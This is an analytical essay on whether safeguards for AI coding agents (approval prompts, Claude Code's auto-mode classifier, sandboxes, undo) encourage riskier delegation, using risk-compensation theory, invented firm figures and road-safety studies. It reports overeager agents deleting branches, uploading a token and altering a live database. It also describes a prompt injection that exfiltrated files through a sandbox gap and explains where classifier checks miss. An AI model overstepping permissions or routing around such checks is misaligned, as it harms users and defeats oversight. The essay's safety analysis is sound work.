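# Judging agent safeguards that lead people to delegate riskier work

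## The disagreement and an example to test it on

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, an agent takes a goal in ordinary language and acts on it itself, often over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the usual tools, and says agents pursue their goals with much less human oversight. Much of the evidence on agents in daily use comes from software development. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

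An agent's mistakes, like its other actions, take effect in the world. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative that its user had not intended. Attackers can also cause harm by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

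### Safeguards, and what people decide when they delegate

A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful agent actions less likely or less harmful. The simplest is the approval prompt, where the agent stops before an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Claude Code began this way, reading files freely but asking before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Prompts depend on people's attention, and people give them little. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, but Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from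 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might check more carefully. Still, in a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review in their own work.

An automatic check leaves the same decision to software. In Claude Code, a classifier, an AI model that sorts proposed actions into safe and risky, examines each action before it runs and lets the safe ones go ahead. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to ordinary approval prompts. A safeguard's catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops. On the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate was 89%, far higher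 than the testers'. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that no defence of this sort will reach 100%.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, distinguishes sandboxes from prompts. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. A sandbox without gaps restricts the agent whatever it attempts. Anthropic describes a gap in one of its own sandboxes, which let the agent contact Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. Outside researchers showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could lead the agent to send the user's files through that permitted connection to the attacker's account.

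Undo mainly limits the damage from a harmful action and does little to make the action less likely. According to Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, Claude Code saves the state of the code before each change so that the user can return to it, but the saved states cover only the agent's direct edits, not the commands it runs. An undo button can also restore less than users expect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, the person who wants it back must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. An email to a customer fails the last condition as soon as the customer reads it. Even with a private file, restoring a saved copy in the paper's tests undid the agent's edit but also erased work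 that another writer had added since.

Delegating to an agent means choosing which task to give it, which files, accounts and systems it may touch, and how closely to watch it. Among the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% restrict what their agents can access, and 65% want the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code ("production" means the live systems that customers use). Developers differ a good deal in how much autonomy they report granting. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2%.

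These choices plausibly respond to safeguards. When the survey asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible, which is roughly what sandboxes, logs and undo do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, also found that trust shifted with the task, and that the students wanted the most control over actions that were both irreversible and visible to others. But people's predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than the behavior itself. The survey by Wu and colleagues found no significant link between granting more autonomy and using safeguards in any of the 110 pairings of activity and safeguard it tested. A survey taken at one moment also can't show how the same person behaves before and after a safeguard is introduced, so the size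 of the response is still unknown.

### Two readings of riskier delegation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. It is also called offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the gains from safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the theory, says the response can offset part of a safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. Aeroplanes are its example of the last case. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. Once people were flying in large numbers, further safety work made each flight much safer with little offsetting response, because passengers gain almost nothing from a recklessly flown plane. The essay's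 rule of thumb is to expect a large response where fear of an accident keeps people from doing much that they would otherwise do. Many organisations are probably in that position with the work they still keep from agents.

On one view, riskier delegation offsets the safety gain. An organisation installs a safeguard to reduce accidents. If its staff then give the agent wider access or stop watching it, accidents may not fall at all, even though each action has become safer. That improvement doesn't help a customer whose records the agent has deleted. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) hold a version of this view in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, warning that easy and reliable undo may tempt developers to weaken the checks that come before an action.

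The other reading is that the riskier work is itself the benefit. People had reasons to want that work done and held back only because the agent was too dangerous, so a safeguard that lets them go ahead gives them what they wanted. Anthropic reasons this way when it reports that it now routinely gives its agents access it would have refused a year earlier, and that this has made its developers more productive. In its announcement of undo, it also presented the feature to customers as a way to "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Anthropic earns more when people delegate more to the agents it sells, which is a reason to check its figures, but whether the argument is right does not depend on who makes it.

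Both sides can accept every fact about a case and still disagree about whether to count the added harm against the safeguard. The first side does, because it thinks people's behaviour has offset the protection the safeguard gave. The second attributes the harm to the added work, as one of the ordinary drawbacks of doing that work. Both views run into problems when taken to an extreme. If a safeguard fails whenever harm does not fall, then delegating nothing always gives the best result, and a firm could do that without any safeguard. If added work always excuses added harm, then no amount of damage would ever count against a safeguard, as long as somebody had chosen to delegate the work that caused it. It is more useful to ask which conditions favour each view, and that is easier to answer with numbers.

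### A firm with two kinds of task

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm delegates 1,000 routine tasks to an agent each month. Each task is worth $50 and carries a 1% chance of a harm costing $1,000. The expected loss per task, the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost, is $10. In an average month, the firm suffers 10 harms and loses $10,000. Its net value, the worth of the delegated work minus the expected loss, is $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000.

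The firm also has production tasks, such as changes to the system that takes its customers' orders. Each is worth $300, but an agent working on one has a 5% chance of causing a harm that costs $10,000. The expected harm is therefore $500 a task, and the firm would lose an average of $200 on each task it delegated, so it doesn't delegate any.

Then the firm installs a safeguard that stops 80% of harms, which lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.2% on a routine task and from 5% to 1% on a production task. The expected loss on a production task is now $100, less than the $300 the task is worth, so the firm starts delegating 900 production tasks a month. It still delegates its 1,000 routine tasks.

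| Invented monthly figures | Tasks | Worth of the work | Harms | Losses | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: routine tasks only | 1,000 | $50,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| After: routine tasks | 1,000 | $50,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $48,000 |
| After: production tasks | 900 | $270,000 | 9 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| After: all tasks | 1,900 | $320,000 | 11 | $92,000 | $228,000 |

The 80% catch rate is at least realistic as a test result. Besides the 89% in its experiment, Anthropic reports that its automatic check catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. A catch rate from a developer's test cases may not carry over to a firm's own work, but the example doesn't depend on the exact rate.

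People could disagree about whether the safeguard worked, depending on which figure they look at. A manager who looks only at the incident count sees harms rise from 10 to 11 a month and might conclude that the safeguard did nothing. But losses have risen from $10,000 to $92,000 because nine of the eleven harms now cost $10,000 each, which the incident count doesn't reflect. The finance department sees net value rise from $40,000 to $228,000 and would be alarmed at any proposal to remove the safeguard.

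None of them has made an arithmetical mistake. The totals also leave out several things that could change the verdict, among them who pays the $92,000 and whether the firm is right about the 1%. Judging the case takes six steps, in an order that lets the later ones build on the earlier:

1. Decide what would have happened without the safeguard. The firm might have gone on withholding production tasks, or a more reliable model might have persuaded it to delegate some of them anyway.
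2. Split the change in harm into the part that the safeguard would have caused with the same work as before, and the part that comes from the firm's new choices.
3. Choose what to divide the harm by, whether actions, tasks, users or value produced, or decide to leave it as a total. Published safety figures already contain such a choice, and it needs checking.
4. Value the 900 production tasks, and set that value against the losses they bring.
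5. Correct for mistaken beliefs about how well the safeguard works, and for harm that falls on people who had no say in the decision and no share in the $228,000.
6. Treat rare and irreversible losses separately, because a monthly average reveals little about a single loss that the firm could not survive.

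## Decide what would have happened without the safeguard

The firm's harms rise from 10 to 11 a month only if it would have kept withholding its production tasks without the safeguard. A bolder firm might already have been delegating all 900 of them unprotected. With a 5% chance of harm on each (the figures are still invented), the production tasks would cause 45 harms a month and the routine tasks another 10, for a total of 55, which the same safeguard would cut to 11. Once the safeguard is running, the two firms have the same agent, tasks and number of harms. They differ in their comparator, meaning what would have happened without the safeguard. The comparator also determines whether losses in dollars go up or down. They rise from $10,000 to $92,000 in the cautious firm and fall from $460,000 to $92,000 in the bold one.

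Most firms will compare against last month's record because they already have it. This works only if nothing except the safeguard would have changed since then, which is a strong assumption when new models arrive every few months.

### One automatic check, several earlier habits

The verdict on Claude Code's automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, depends on what would have happened without it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without any check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything the filter flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent's arguments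 can't influence the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where attackers hide instructions.

In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. On 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%. The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of those but blocked 8.5% of benign actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

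The 17% figure is nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed, because all 52 come from cases where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user was doing before, as Anthropic says. Some users had switched off permission prompts, which lets every harmful action through, so the check is a large improvement for them. For a user who had carefully reviewed every action, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression".

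Assume that careful reviewers miss 5% of harmful actions (this figure is not measured), that everyone keeps the same tasks, and that agents attempt harmful actions equally often for careful reviewers and for people who run them without checks. If a share *s* of adopters used to run agents without checks and the rest reviewed carefully, the average miss rate before adoption was *s* × 100% + (1 − *s*) × 5%. After adoption, it is 17% for everyone. The two rates are equal when *s* = (17 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 13%, so total harm falls if more than that share had been running agents without checks. At the ends of the confidence interval for the 17% figure, the break-even share is about 4% or about 26%.

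Anthropic later reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed, which is well above 13% but just short of 26%. This figure is a share of sessions, not of adopters. Some of those sessions may also have run in isolated environments, the only place where Anthropic recommends bypassing the checks, so a missed action there would have done little damage.

Manual review is probably worse than the 5% figure implies. The hired testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and if real reviewers miss more than 17%, the check reduces harm even if nobody had been bypassing review. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Developers who review code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving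 actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. People can be more demanding when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission requests.

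So probably few adopters would otherwise have reviewed each command carefully. But some would have, and their miss rate would more than triple, from 5% to 17%, even as the average across all adopters fell. This became more important as the check spread. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered it to people who wanted longer tasks with fewer interruptions, as a less risky alternative to skipping all permissions. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on several plans. That also moved people who had been answering prompts, so Anthropic now compared the check with an average user clicking through them. Each comparison suited the decision Anthropic was making at the time, but neither suits a bank whose engineers read every command.

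Anthropic also has evidence from real use, but it is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may include more of the work in which serious harm is possible. Some of the gap could therefore come from the tasks rather than the check.

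The miss rate varies widely with the test. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's equivalent check for Codex stopped 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test set. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested later versions of three products on harder cases. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the requests often left out an important limit, such as whose files the agent could delete. Codex's checker approved 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Claude Code's approved 54%.

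With a 54% miss rate, the break-even share rises from 13% to about 52%. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's checker missed only 8% of the same actions, which would lower the break-even share to about 3%. Both miss rates come from only 24 actions, and repeated runs on the original requests gave 10 to 16 misses. The reason for the misses is more informative than the exact rate. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The person who wrote the request may well know that the files belong to a colleague, so careful human review has an advantage in these cases that a better classifier, given the same text, can't remove.

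The rate of harm without any checks also varies with the agent's model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested coding agents on 682 tasks in which doing what was asked could cause harm. With no approval step, an agent built on the model GLM-5.3-Flash ended in harm on 19.7% of the tasks. With Claude Code's auto mode the figure was 14.8%, about a quarter lower. The comparison isn't clean, because the auto mode runs used different surrounding software and a substitute model for the classifier. One reason for the modest gain is that the check judges the command, and a harmless-looking command can run a script that does the damage. Changing the agent's model made a far bigger difference than adding the check. An agent built on the older DeepSeek-V3.2, also with no approval step, caused harm on 52.7% of the tasks. A firm that upgrades its model and adds a check in the same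 month could easily attribute to the check a reduction in harm that came from the new model.

### What people would have delegated anyway

All of these comparisons hold the tasks fixed. Knowing whether a safeguard changed what people delegate also requires knowing what they would have delegated without it, and the evidence on that is weaker.

People are delegating more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in more turns (a turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop), around 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance. Between October 2025 and January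 2026, the longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users give to Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of users made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours, and by May 2026 25.6% did. For requests estimated to take more than an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the time estimates as a guide to the direction of change, not its exact size. The shares could also rise if users sent more requests, because each request is another chance to cross a threshold.

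The type of work may be a better guide to risk than task length, since long tasks are not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%. This category is the closest to the firm's production tasks. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

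People also answer far fewer prompts once a safeguard reviews actions for them. In an internal snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues use as an illustration, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven, and the agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases, so a person had to step in only three times. But much of the supervision this replaced may have been nominal, since people approve prompts so readily (93% of them in Anthropic's first account of auto mode).

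None of this shows that safeguards caused riskier delegation, and the timing rules out a simple version of that claim. Anthropic collected its figures on approvals and turn length before it released auto mode, so users in that data who turned on full automatic approval were working without auto mode's check. OpenAI introduced its reviewer in late April 2026, near the end of the period in which Codex tasks grew. Sandboxes existed earlier and may have contributed, but so may several other factors.

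People might have delegated more without the safeguard simply because they learned what an agent can do by using it. Models also improved. Anthropic points out that turn length rose smoothly and didn't jump with each new model, which is evidence against better models being the whole explanation. Better models could still have encouraged people gradually, as users found out what each one could handle. Claude Code showed approval prompts by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. When Anthropic later changed the default, automatic approval was bound to spread even among people whose trust in the agent hadn't changed.

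The users also changed. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter at about the same time. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of the year. Comparing users at a single moment can also mislead. Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests, but the busiest developers may be the most eager to turn it on.

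A staggered rollout would do better. Suppose the firm in the example installs its safeguard in March, a similar firm waits until June, and both get a better model in April. By May, the first firm has gone from no delegated production tasks to 900, and the second from none to 200 (another invented number). The second firm's increase must be due to the model or to something else the two firms have in common. If the first firm would have followed the same path without the safeguard, the safeguard accounts for 700 of its 900 tasks. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

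Researchers already use designs of this kind to study coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracts the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies a similar design to the speed and quality of software projects, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who were using the new agents in one week of January 2026 with colleagues who never used them. But all three study the adoption of AI tools, not the addition of a safeguard to an agent that people already had, so they don't show whether adding a sandbox leads people to give an agent access to the production database.

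Anthropic may have the data to find out what would have happened without the safeguard. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended the default to every plan. Anthropic could compare how the work people delegated changed in the two groups before that extension. The differences between Enterprise customers and individuals would matter only if their delegation was already growing at different rates. A harder problem is that Anthropic stopped charging for auto mode's check on the affected plans a week before the switch, so any increase in delegation could be partly a response to the lower price.

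Randomisation would remove most of these doubts. A company could randomly choose which teams get the safeguard first, assigning whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share code and copy each other's habits. It would need to record harms, which systems the agents touch, and how closely people watch the agents. It should also keep each team in its assigned group even if some members turn the feature off, since those members are unlikely to be typical. This would take little extra work for any developer that already releases features in stages.

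### Work that people did before

In both the cautious firm and the bold one, nobody does the production tasks if the agent doesn't. But in many firms people were already doing them, and people make mistakes too. Suppose the firm's staff had been handling the 900 production tasks, with a 1.5% chance of harm on each. They would cause 13.5 harms a month, and the agent's routine tasks would add 10, for a total of 23.5. The safeguard reduces that total to 11. If a mistake by a person costs the same $10,000 as one by the agent, losses fall too.

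| Who does the production tasks without the safeguard (invented monthly figures) | Harms without it | Harms with it | Losses without it | Losses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 11 | $10,000 | $92,000 |
| Staff | 23.5 | 11 | $145,000 | $92,000 |
| The agent, unprotected | 55 | 11 | $460,000 | $92,000 |

If staff did the work before, there is little reason to call the new delegation reckless, since the agent is now safer at these tasks than the people it replaced. But the benefit is also smaller, because the firm was already getting the $270,000 worth of production work and gains only staff time and lower losses.

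Usage data rarely show which comparator is right. OpenAI found that over a quarter of the work its own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Engineers might have done that work before, or it might never have been done. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) links the adoption of Claude Code to developers' first use of programming languages they hadn't worked in. That sounds more like new work, but the paper describes the result as associational because no outside event pushed people to adopt the agent. A firm can learn more by sampling its own delegated tasks and asking who did that kind of work a year ago. The human error rate is harder to get because agents leave detailed logs and people mostly don't, so incident records probably undercount staff mistakes.

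Staff will often have done some of the work but not all of it. At a 1.5% harm rate, the firm's harms fall if staff had been doing more than about 67 of the 900 production tasks, but its losses fall only if they had been doing more than about 547.

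## Split the change in harm into two parts

Once a firm has settled on a comparator, it can separate what the safeguard did from what people did in response. Total harm is the number of tasks of each type multiplied by the harm rate for that type, added up over all types. Write *n* and *h* for the number of tasks and the harm rate without the safeguard, and *n′* and *h′* for the same quantities with it. For each type of task,

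*n′h′* − *nh* = *n*(*h′* − *h*) + (*n′* − *n*)*h′*

The term *n*(*h′* − *h*) is the direct effect, the change in harm that the safeguard would cause if people delegated the same tasks in the same way as before. The term (*n′* − *n*)*h′* is the delegation response, the further change from people delegating more tasks, riskier tasks or tasks with less supervision.

In the cautious firm (all its figures are invented), the safeguard lowers the harm rate on 1,000 routine tasks a month from 1% to 0.2%, so the direct effect is −8 harms a month. The firm delegated no production tasks before the safeguard, so they don't change the direct effect. It now delegates 900 a month, each with a 1% risk of harm, so the delegation response is +9 harms a month. The offset fraction is the harm added by the delegation response divided by the harm removed by the direct effect, here 9/8, or 112.5%. A routine harm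 costs $1,000 and a production harm costs $10,000, so in dollars the direct effect is −$8,000, the delegation response is +$90,000, and the offset fraction is 1,125%.

The split depends on what the firm would have done without the safeguard. If it would have delegated 200 production tasks anyway, at the unprotected 5% risk, the lower risk on those 200 counts as a benefit of the safeguard, and only the other 700 tasks count as a response to it.

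| Delegated without the safeguard (invented monthly figures) | Direct effect | Delegation response | Change in harms | Offset fraction, harms | Offset fraction, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks only | −8 | +9 | +1 | 112.5% | 1,125% |
| Routine tasks and 200 production tasks | −16 | +7 | −9 | 44% | 80% |
| Routine tasks and 900 production tasks | −44 | 0 | −44 | 0% | 0% |

The calculation also works the other way round, with the old harm rates applied to the new tasks. The cautious firm would then count 45 harms added and 44 prevented. The total is still +1, but 36 of the 44 "prevented" harms are on production tasks that the firm would not have delegated without the safeguard. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, make the same objection to press reports that airbags had saved some 3,000 lives. That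 figure is right only if all those people would have had the same accident in a car without an airbag. A vendor's count of harmful actions blocked has the same weakness.

People can also respond by watching the agent less, even if they delegate no extra tasks. Suppose the firm's staff stop looking over routine work, and the harm rate for that work settles at 0.4% instead of 0.2% (another invented figure). Routine harms then fall from 10 to 4 instead of 2. The direct effect is still −8, and the two extra harms belong to the delegation response. A firm that only compared harm rates before and after would conclude that its safeguard was weaker than it is. To avoid this, the firm can count watched and unwatched tasks as separate types, or test the safeguard on its old work under the old supervision.

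### How much extra delegation cancels the gain

With only one type of task, total harm rises when *n′h′* > *nh*, or equivalently when *n′/n* > *h/h′*, meaning that delegation grows by a larger factor than the harm rate falls. A safeguard with catch rate *c* multiplies the harm rate by 1 − *c*, so harm rises only if delegation grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*). That threshold is 2 for a 50% catch rate, 5 for 80%, and 20 for 95%. If delegation grows by a factor *g*, the offset fraction is (*g* − 1)(1 − *c*)/*c*. Tripling the amount of work behind an 80% safeguard therefore cancels half of the gain.

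These are large increases, and a firm that just does more of the same work may never reach them. A change in the kind of work people delegate can matter far more than a change in the amount. The firm in the example less than doubles its number of tasks, but its harms rise because a protected production task is still five times as likely to go wrong as a protected routine one. The safeguard prevents eight routine harms a month, and each production task adds an expected hundredth of a harm, so harms rise once the firm delegates more than 800 production tasks. Losses rise after only 80, because each production task adds an expected loss of $100 and the safeguard saves $8,000 on routine work.

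### A model of how far people relax

The arithmetic shows how large a response would cancel a safeguard's benefit, but not how large a response to expect. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) presents a model in which a single parameter, the coefficient of diminishing returns, measures the offset. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007) sets out the model's equations. A person's expected loss is π(*y*) × *L*(*x*), where π(*y*) is the probability of an accident when the person spends *y* on avoiding one, counting time and attention as money. *L*(*x*) is the loss if an accident happens, which falls as the level of safety regulation *x* rises.

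The person can't change *x*, so they choose *y* to make π(*y*)*L*(*x*) + *y* as small as possible. They keep adding care until another dollar of it would save exactly one dollar of expected loss. When regulation reduces *L*, that last dollar of care saves less than a dollar, so they take less care and accidents become more likely.

For a small improvement in safety, the share that this reaction cancels is (π′)²/(ππ″), where π is the probability of an accident, π′ is the rate at which extra care lowers it, and π″ measures how quickly that benefit tails off. If the benefit tails off quickly, a small cut in care restores the balance and the offset is small. If doubling your care halves your chance of an accident, the ratio is one half, and a device that reduces the loss from each accident by 10% lowers expected loss by only about 5%. If instead each extra dollar of care cuts the probability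 by the same percentage, however careful you already are, the ratio is one and the whole benefit disappears. When the returns to care tail off more slowly than that, the ratio is above one and expected loss rises. Nganje and colleagues call this dominant offsetting, as opposed to partial offsetting. Hause also shows that more risk-averse people offset relatively more.

Undo fits this model fairly well. It reduces the harm from a mistake, and people can respond by reading the agent's proposed actions less carefully. The firm's 900 production tasks fit less well, because *Notes on risk compensation* models people taking less care over an existing activity, and the firm is starting one that used to be too dangerous.

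The model also assumes a device that reduces the loss from an accident, whereas automatic checks and sandboxes mostly make accidents less likely. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, show that in their model loss-reducing devices always lead people to take less care, while devices that prevent accidents can lead them to take more or less. For example, a drowsiness alarm replaces a rest stop, but better brakes may make it more worthwhile to stay alert. An automatic check could work like the brakes if it passes only a few doubtful actions to a person, because attention to each one is then worth more. It could equally replace care, as the alarm does. So theory doesn't settle whether a check makes people more or less careful, or by how much.

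### What road-safety studies found

Most attempts to measure offsetting concern cars, starting with Peltzman's 1975 study of the first US car safety regulations, which dated from 1966 and required seat belts and other devices. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong describe how Peltzman and a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. They found no benefit. With other factors held constant, the regulations had led to more but milder accidents and left the number of driver deaths unchanged, an offset fraction of about 100%.

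Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes Peltzman's result somewhat differently, as lives saved among car occupants and lost among pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. On Peltzman's theory, protected drivers drive harder because it leaves them more time to earn money. Robertson found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted and pointed to data Peltzman hadn't used, supporting the view that the safety standards reduced deaths.

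Peltzman's method depends entirely on the predicted death rate, because it estimates the benefit as the gap between the predicted and actual rates. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* is most damaging on this point. It reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them unstable and therefore useless for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, and that his comparisons across places and over time gave conflicting results for important factors. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

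Later studies of national trends mostly found a behavioural response, but its size varied between studies. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but concluded that the engineering effects of the safety devices "appear to swamp the behavioural responses". That implies an offset fraction well below 100%. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, found that the estimate depended considerably on the form of the equation, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single estimate of this type.

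Smaller studies can observe the behaviour itself. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of *Traffic Safety and the Driver* (1991), collects many of them, using the formula: actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected change. The offset fraction is simply −*f*. The cases run from no offset to far more than a full one:

- In an experiment on private roads, drivers decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. Faster acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74%.
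- Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The total number of crashes didn't change, because some types became rarer and others more common. The crashes that the brakes seemed to induce were milder than those they prevented, so harm probably fell, though by less than engineers expected.
- Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using the painted ones, the risk was about twice as high.
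- For laws requiring seat belts, the chapter puts *f* between −0.1 and 0.2. The offset is then at most 10%, and drivers may even have become slightly more careful.

The chapter also points out that people can't respond to protection they don't know they have, as with most drivers and the side-guard beams in their car doors. An undo button that a company advertises will probably change what people delegate more than an unadvertised filter on its servers.

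Winston and colleagues followed individual drivers to see who buys safer cars and whether they have accidents afterwards. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, about half of whom had been in an accident between 1992 and 1996, and matched their answers to state accident records, which gave 6,234 yearly observations. During those years, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. The researchers modelled the purchases and accidents together, using insurance discounts and earlier ownership to help predict the purchases.

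Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. The data are weak evidence for that, though. The estimate for airbags is a 20% fall in the chance of an accident with an evident injury or worse, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 69% to a rise of about 29%, which is compatible with no offset, a complete offset or anything in between. The original sample contained only 16 accidents of that severity.

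The expected benefit is uncertain too. Winston and colleagues give the US road-safety regulator's forecast reduction in injuries as 20% in one place and as much as 40% in another. Their central estimate implies no offset if the forecast was 20%, but implies that drivers cancelled half of the benefit if it was 40%.

### Why the estimates disagree

Studies disagree partly because some examine only what happens once a crash has occurred. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares studies of seat belts. Crash tests and studies of police crash reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%. Studies of statewide death rates, which use the different dates on which states introduced belt laws, find a reduction of around 10%. Studies that start with a crash can't detect whether belted drivers crash more often. Their estimates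 may also include the effect of caution, if cautious people are more likely to wear a belt.

If the true direct effect were 45% and the actual effect 10%, and behaviour explained the whole gap, the offset fraction would be about 78%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things in different settings, but don't think this can explain the contrast. But the 1991 chapter also looked at belt laws and found that, after allowing for who started wearing belts, deaths fell by about as much as the belts' effectiveness in crashes would predict. After fifty years of research, estimates of the offset for seat belts still range from almost nothing to most of the benefit.

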